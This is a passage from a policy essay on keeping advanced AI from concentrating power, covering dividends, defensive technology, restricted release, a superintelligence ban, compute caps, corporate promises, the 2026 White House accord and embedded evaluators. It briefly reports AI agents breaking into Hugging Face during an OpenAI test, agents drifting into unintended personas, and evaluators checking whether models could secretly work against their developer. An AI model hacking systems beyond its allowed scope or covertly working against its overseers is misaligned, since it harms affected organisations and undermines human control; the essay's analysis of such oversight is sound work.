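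Such funds mainly spread money. So would Jayapal's "AI Bonds", which would pay Americans from fines and a new tax on companies' use of certain data. The money would matter greatly to people whose wages had disappeared. But if the government no longer feared them, they could lose it as easily as citizens of an oil state can, so a dividend is safest while voters can still punish anyone who cuts it. A fund large enough to control the AI companies would take power from the people who control them now, but would give it to whoever ran the fund.

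### Tools for defence and for citizens

Vitalik Buterin, the cryptocurrency founder whose gift made the Future of Life Institute rich, suggested in 2023 that people should speed up technologies that favour defence. He called this "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised or democratic. Switzerland's mountains have made it hard to conquer, and Buterin wants technology that gives everyone similar protection. Air filters would slow the spread of an engineered virus, for example, and mathematical proofs could rule out whole classes of software flaws.

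One of his examples, Community Notes, is already widely used on the social network X. It lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. A correction appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, so neither side can get one published by numbers alone. But Musk owns X and could change the rules or abolish the system, and users could do little except leave.

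Many technologies do not clearly favour attack or defence. A program that finds flaws in software helps both owners who want to fix them and thieves who want to exploit them. Defence against viruses and hackers would also do little to stop a president who already commanded the police and the army. Buterin himself does not rely on defence alone, and in 2025 he suggested developing the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two if superintelligence came too fast.

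In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposes AI that would directly help citizens understand politics and contest power. It would first make voters better informed. Hall cites research by Snyder and Strömberg, who found that more intensive newspaper coverage led to better-informed voters and harder-working legislators. Each citizen could then have an AI agent that read council minutes, claimed benefits and suggested how to vote. Finally, binding rules would prevent the AI companies from using these agents for their own purposes.

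Hall's own experiments suggest that this will be difficult. His AI's recommendations on shareholder proposals matched those of professional advisers quite well until he reworded the proposals slightly. Agents given repetitive, grinding work more often took on the persona of aggrieved Marxists, which is a problem if they are meant to represent someone with other views. When he asked a group of agents to govern themselves, they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and did almost nothing else.

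Ownership is a harder problem. Hall imagines a citizen who tells her agent to file a complaint against the company that built it, and asks whose side the agent would take. He wants agents to owe their users something like a lawyer's duty to a client, and he wants technical means of detecting a breach. Open weights would help, because she could run the agent on a computer that she or her local library controlled. But the company could still respond with a thousand agents to her one. Hall advises Meta and the cryptocurrency arm of Marc Andreessen's investment firm. He says his writing is independent of this work, and the kind of rules he proposes would bind Meta.

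### When wide access arms the wrong people

The main argument for restricted release is that wide access would reach the rare people who would kill on an enormous scale if they had the means. If one person in ten million would do so, a model with a billion users would have about 100 such users, whereas one that only 1,000 vetted people could use would almost certainly have none. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that very capable AI would give more people the ability to create destructive technologies, outside the social and legal systems that normally hold people responsible. A company that discovers a danger in a model it hosts can block the dangerous use the same day, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

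The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a model often lacks the information to tell good uses from bad ones. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, but a spam filter or a bank can detect what happens next. They also regard restricting access to models as brittle. As training gets cheaper, more people can build a dangerous model, and a society that relied on keeping such models secret would have few other defences after a leak. Restriction would also concentrate power in the few companies allowed to have the models.

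Whether spreading AI more widely would prevent domination depends heavily on how fast AI advances. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, which would give defenders time to adapt. Defenders might not have that time if capabilities jumped within months. Some fields are also easier to defend than others. A company can repair software worldwide within days, but in 2020 it took about eleven months to get from the genome of the Covid virus to the first authorised Western vaccines, and much longer to vaccinate most people.

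The clearest evidence that AI can do serious damage by hacking came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it came from a test inside OpenAI and limits on public release would not have prevented it. But OpenAI was able to trace and contain the agents, which nobody could have done if a criminal had been running a downloaded model on his own machines.

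The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, published in 2026, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of those who could use AI completed the main series of tasks, and about 7% of those who had only the internet did. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. A later analysis of all the tasks together suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. AI has improved since the trial, and it might help a trained biologist more than a novice.

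This uncertainty is a reason to delay some releases, because a developer can publish a model later but cannot take it back. Delay also supports resilience by giving defenders time to repair software or stock vaccines, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that they will need those defences eventually. But the developer could also use the time to become unassailable, and then nobody could make it share the model. The case for withholding a model is therefore strongest when the danger is specific, such as help with making a pathogen, and someone outside the company can review the decision after a fixed time.

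Aguirre proposes restricting the kind of AI as well as who receives it. He wants developers to build "Tool AI", which can be very capable but does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Many people could safely have a superhuman tool for designing aircraft wings, but a tool for designing viruses would be dangerous however narrow it was, so someone would still have to decide who receives such tools.

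### Giving the strongest systems to several institutions

Developers have many options between keeping a model secret and making it public. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages over nine months in 2019 while it studied possible misuse. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but Solaiman notes that the weights leaked 12 days after the first release.

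If a model is too dangerous to release publicly, a developer could share it with bodies that have reason to check one another. A legislature could use it to look for flaws in a president's proposals. Congress did something similar in 1974, when it created its own budget office so that it would not have to rely on the president's figures. Auditors could use the model to search for secret loyalties, which they would probably miss with weaker AI. Several states could hold the model so that none could surprise the others.

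Sharing a model in this way carries a risk of theft. If 20 institutions held the weights and each had a 2% chance of having them stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 33%. With five institutions it would be about 10%. It would be safer for the institutions to use the model on the developer's computers. But the developer could then watch them, or cut them off during the crisis in which they needed the model. It would be better for one or two independent bodies to hold the weights under heavy guard and run the model for the rest.

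The institutions would also need enough compute to use the model, for the reasons in the worked example, and they should not all rely on the same model. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside people, the state and companies, and proposes checks and balances among all four. If Congress, the courts and the auditors all consulted copies of one model, one hidden bias could mislead them all at once. Using models from competing developers would give them a better chance of noticing it.

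Developers currently choose who gets access, as Anthropic did when it picked partners to use Claude Mythos Preview. Solaiman points out that restricted access leaves the critical decisions with the organisation that already has the power. Governments could make this choice instead. In September 2026 US senators discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' models, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). But the president can fire the commerce secretary, and a president who wanted unchecked power would have a strong reason to keep the best AI away from anyone who might limit that power.

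A safer law would name the offices that receive access, including the leaders of the opposition, the supreme court and the national auditor, so that no president or chief executive could leave out their critics. Companies and hospitals that needed a model for their own defence could apply to an independent panel, and appeal to a court if the panel refused. Access for foreign governments would be harder to guarantee, because no domestic law could entitle them to a model that the home government wanted to keep. Allies would have to bargain for access, and a rival such as China would probably trust only a model that it could run and inspect on its own territory.

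## Can law stop or bind those who build it?

Even if governments share the strongest AI widely, somebody will still hold it. A law could go further and forbid anyone to build it or, failing that, let developers continue under rules that neither they nor the government could lift alone. No country has banned superintelligence, so the case for a ban has to rely on comparisons with other dangerous technologies. There is more evidence about rules, because companies and governments made many promises in 2026 and we can check what became of them.

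### A ban, and who would enforce it

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes a detailed case for prohibition in *Keep the Future Human*. He would allow the Tool AI described earlier but forbid any system that matches or exceeds the most capable people in autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once. Chess programs would stay legal because they excel only at chess, as would chatbots that wait for instructions, because they have little autonomy.

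Inspectors cannot measure the autonomy of a model that does not exist yet, so Aguirre would limit computing instead. Developers would have to report how much they use. Governments would cap the computing used to train a model, which limits how capable it becomes, and the computing used to run it, which limits how fast it works. The few companies that make advanced chips would build these limits into the hardware, much as phone makers build in security features. Anyone who developed AI with all three properties would also be liable for any harm it caused, however careful they had been.

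The case for a ban is that if superintelligence is never built, nobody can use it to dominate others and nobody has to decide whom to trust with it. Aguirre adds that the winner of a race to build AGI would gain little, because AGI would absorb power rather than grant it. He may be wrong if researchers learn to make AI obedient, but people would then have even more reason to fear its owner.

A ban would do less about AI just below the limit, which might still replace many soldiers and officials.

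Governments would also have to keep lowering the limit. Suppose a treaty capped training at 10^27 arithmetic operations. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, as it roughly has, then after two years developers could train a model within the cap that would have needed nine times as much computing at the start. To keep capability constant for five years, governments would have to lower the cap by a factor of 243, to about 4 × 10^24. Each reduction would subject smaller companies to the limit, and eventually universities. The cap itself might slow the gains in efficiency, because researchers test many new methods in large experiments.

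Better algorithms would make cheating easier too. If a government had hidden enough chips to train a forbidden model in 12 months, and inspectors had a 20% chance of finding them each month, the government would have about a 7% chance (0.8^12) of finishing unnoticed. If more efficient methods cut the work to four months, the chance would rise to about 41%.

Past treaties have had mixed results. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. It could do so partly because the convention had no inspectors. Nuclear inspectors have done better, since enriching uranium takes large and unusual equipment. Frontier AI is more like uranium enrichment in this respect because of the chips it needs. But the nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons while the rest promised not to acquire any. If an AI treaty made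 a similar exception for the leading governments' own laboratories, it would create the monopoly it was meant to prevent.

Whoever enforced the ban would gain a great deal of power. An agency that could shut down any large data centre could cripple a rival's economy while sparing its friends. Vitalik Buterin's 2025 proposal for an emergency cut in computing would make such favouritism very difficult. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week, and the approval would be identical for every chip, so the bodies could not stop one company's machines without stopping everyone's. But any one of the three could threaten to halt the world's AI unless it got its way.

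A ban that worked everywhere would be the surest protection against domination by superintelligence. But if only law-abiding countries obeyed it, it could be worse than no ban, because a secret project would then have no competitors. Aguirre thinks a ban is practical and that only the political will is missing.

### Rules for those who continue

If development continues, developers could train AI to obey the law and refuse illegal orders, even from its owner. Auditors could search a model for secret loyalties, with access to its training data and every earlier model that helped build it. Companies could also divide authority among staff, so that one team trained the model, another guarded its weights, and both had to agree before anyone could change what the model obeyed.

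These arrangements work better if employees can report violations. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside safety evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. A law could prevent some of these disputes by naming in advance the bodies to which employees may disclose confidential evidence of danger. But such a law would protect fewer employees as companies replaced their researchers with AI.

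Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June 2026 essay that proposed a coalition of democracies, also sets out four limits on the state. Amodei wants autonomous weapons to be subject to courts, legislation and senior human overseers rather than blindly follow orders. That might mean giving judges or a legal review panel an off switch, having developers train the weapons to recognise legitimate authority, or both. He would also ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including by the police.

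Amodei's third proposal would close a loophole that lets American agencies buy information people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. AI could infer intimate details about almost everyone from this data. His final proposal would give anyone facing hostile government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory case, a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use in that case. He compares this to the right to a lawyer.

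| Safeguard | Whom it restrains | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| AI trained to obey the law | Owners and users | The developer, by retraining it, or a ruler who controls lawmaking |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Company leaders and infiltrators | The company, unless a law requires them |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employers | Legislators, or an employer who no longer needs human staff |
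| Divided authority in a company | The chief executive | The board, or whoever controls it |
| Autonomous weapons that answer to courts | The president and commanders | Anyone able to retrain or replace the weapons |
| Ban on using them at home | The army and police | Congress, or a president who defies it |
| Limits on buying data | Police and intelligence agencies | Congress, or an agency that breaks the law in secret |
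| Equal AI for citizens | Prosecutors and regulators | Congress, or a company that withdraws the model |

The off switch is probably the most valuable of Amodei's four proposals, because it would still work after a president had dismissed every official who disagreed with him. It would have to be built into the weapons before the army came to depend on them. The right to equal AI is weaker than it sounds, because a prosecutor's office could afford to run the same model many more times than the defendant.

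### A dismissed chief executive and a dropped promise

Two cases show how well companies have restrained themselves so far. The first is the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman. OpenAI was unusual because a nonprofit board controlled it and investors had no vote. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to go. Many stood to lose money, since OpenAI had been preparing to let staff sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

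OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman but not the means to run the company afterwards. They might have done better if they had explained their decision. Because they gave the staff no detailed evidence, it would be unfair to conclude that the employees simply chose money over safety. A law firm later found that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

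Automation could make a similar dispute end differently. A board would have less to fear from mass resignations if AI did most of the work. But if the AI took its orders from the chief executive, he could ignore his dismissal without the support of 700 people.

The second case is Anthropic's promise, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The promise now applies mainly when pausing would do Anthropic little competitive harm. Companies are under the most pressure to cut corners when the race is close, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic keep going, though its defenders can point to the danger of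 less careful rivals.

Amodei has defended flexible policies in general, writing that a company committed to a fixed list of safety requirements may spend 95% of its effort on ones that turn out to matter little, while missing the biggest risks. That is a good reason to revise a list of tests, but a weaker one to drop a promise to stop. Anthropic dropped its promise easily, which shows how little a company's promise to itself can bind it.

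On 12 September 2026, after researchers left Anthropic and warned about the dangers of AI, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). His proposal is consistent with the change in February, since he was asking companies to slow down together. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Coordinating the pace is legally risky, and private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

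### What governments can compel

The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI, test their models, require changes and, as a last resort, order a model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

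The EU bases its maximum fine on a company's turnover in the previous year, so the limit is low for a company that is growing quickly. In 2026 the Commission could fine Anthropic at most about $138 million, which the company took in every 18 hours during the third quarter. Losing its European customers would hurt far more. But the EU's law exempts military and national-security uses, and it mostly applies to models that companies offer in Europe. It would do little about a model that an American company kept for its own research, or about an American president's robots.

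American states have mostly required developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety audits. An audit can expose a danger, but someone other than the auditor has to act on it. Amodei, whose company supported SB 315, considers it transparency legislation and says governments now need to do more.

California's SB 813 addresses a different problem: a company can choose an undemanding auditor. According to Crowell & Moring, the new legislation creates a process for validating AI auditors. As first introduced in 2025, the bill would also have given developers some protection from lawsuits if an approved body had certified their models. Such protection encourages companies to accept inspection, but also to look for a lenient inspector.

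Congress could override all of these state laws, and in January 2026 the US Justice Department set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, covers many of the same subjects but has no legal force. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord does not set a common method of testing or appoint a common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could therefore comply by hiring an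 auditor of its choice and passing a test of its choice.

### What the autumn's promises have produced

Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December and agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire its auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These deadlines make failure easier to notice, but there is no penalty for missing one.

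President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. It has until 1 February to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The Justice Department has since created its own task force to work with it, but neither has imposed any new limit on a developer.

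The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. In their separate accounts of the agreement, the United States calls the subject "super intelligence" and expects the next exchange "by November", while China calls it AI and says "in November", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to share methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

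Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. By early December there was no public report that the promised exchange had taken place. A warning channel would not limit what either country may build, but it could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, particularly if either were thinking of sabotaging the other's data centres.

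Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, have made the most progress. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo does embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the attack did come from a test inside OpenAI.

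Anthropic started embedded evaluation in September with the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies said each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic also admitted that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools.

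Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can redact a few categories of information agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Only METR has these terms so far. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

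As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. If the sources are right, Anthropic's terms improved a great deal within ten days, and no law would stop them from getting worse again.

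OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other groups on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice. It will publish two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

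In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The rule about conversations seems the most serious restriction, because employees probably know about problems that nobody wrote down. OpenAI can refuse to confirm what they say, although Apollo may then report the refusal.

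None of these agreements gives an evaluator the power to stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss them.

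### Restraining companies without freeing presidents

A government agency with the power to act on what evaluators find could stop a reckless company, but the government could also use that power to punish a company that refuses an improper order.

Something like this happened in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic went to court. If Trump had also been able to block the release of its models, his threat would have been much stronger.

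The new arrangements in Washington could make such pressure easier to apply. Under the memorandum that created the Justice Department's task force, prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they open an AI investigation or bring charges (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). This could keep offices from duplicating work, but it could also let an administration protect companies that cooperate with it and pursue those that don't.

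Leaving the restraint to companies has the opposite fault, because it lets a private firm decide what an elected government may do. That is strange, even if many people would be glad that Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance. If developers trained weapons to refuse illegal orders, someone at those companies would have to turn the law into training instructions, and an executive could use that step to make the weapons loyal to himself. Amodei's right to equal AI would likewise make citizens depend on the companies that supply it.

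Amodei wants to limit both governments and companies. He would have an outside body test the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only on these grounds, with protection against political favouritism. He compares this to how aviation authorities certify aircraft. He also thinks companies need more separation of powers than is usual in business, and offers Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, as a start.

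His plan would block deployment, but a company might claim that it had not deployed a model it used only for its own research. That is the kind of model most likely to produce a runaway lead, so the law should also cover internal use.

It also matters who does the testing. A president could pressure a government agency by dismissing its head. Private testers would be harder for a president to control, but they might be lenient towards the companies that pay them, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. Dividing the decision among different kinds of bodies would help with both problems. Suppose each body has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous model and a 10% chance of rejecting a safe one, and their mistakes are independent.

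| Approval needed from | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two bodies | 1% | 19% |
| Any two of three bodies | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The last arrangement is better than a single body in both respects, but only if its three bodies are independent. If the president controlled two of them, the other would make no difference. One might answer to the president, another to Congress with seats for the opposition, and the third might be a panel of judges. They would have to publish their reasons, and a company could appeal.

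The same principle could apply to the rules that autonomous weapons follow, so that neither the manufacturer nor the president could change them alone. The law would have to specify what happens when the three bodies fail to agree. Delaying a model's release costs money and postpones its benefits, whereas delaying a weapon's response to a foreign attack could lose a war. But if the bodies deadlock over whether to use such weapons against the country's own citizens, the weapons should not be used.

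Companies and presidents will resist limits on themselves, but each has reason to want limits on the other. Congress could put both sets of limits into one law, so that neither side could get limits on the other without accepting limits on itself.
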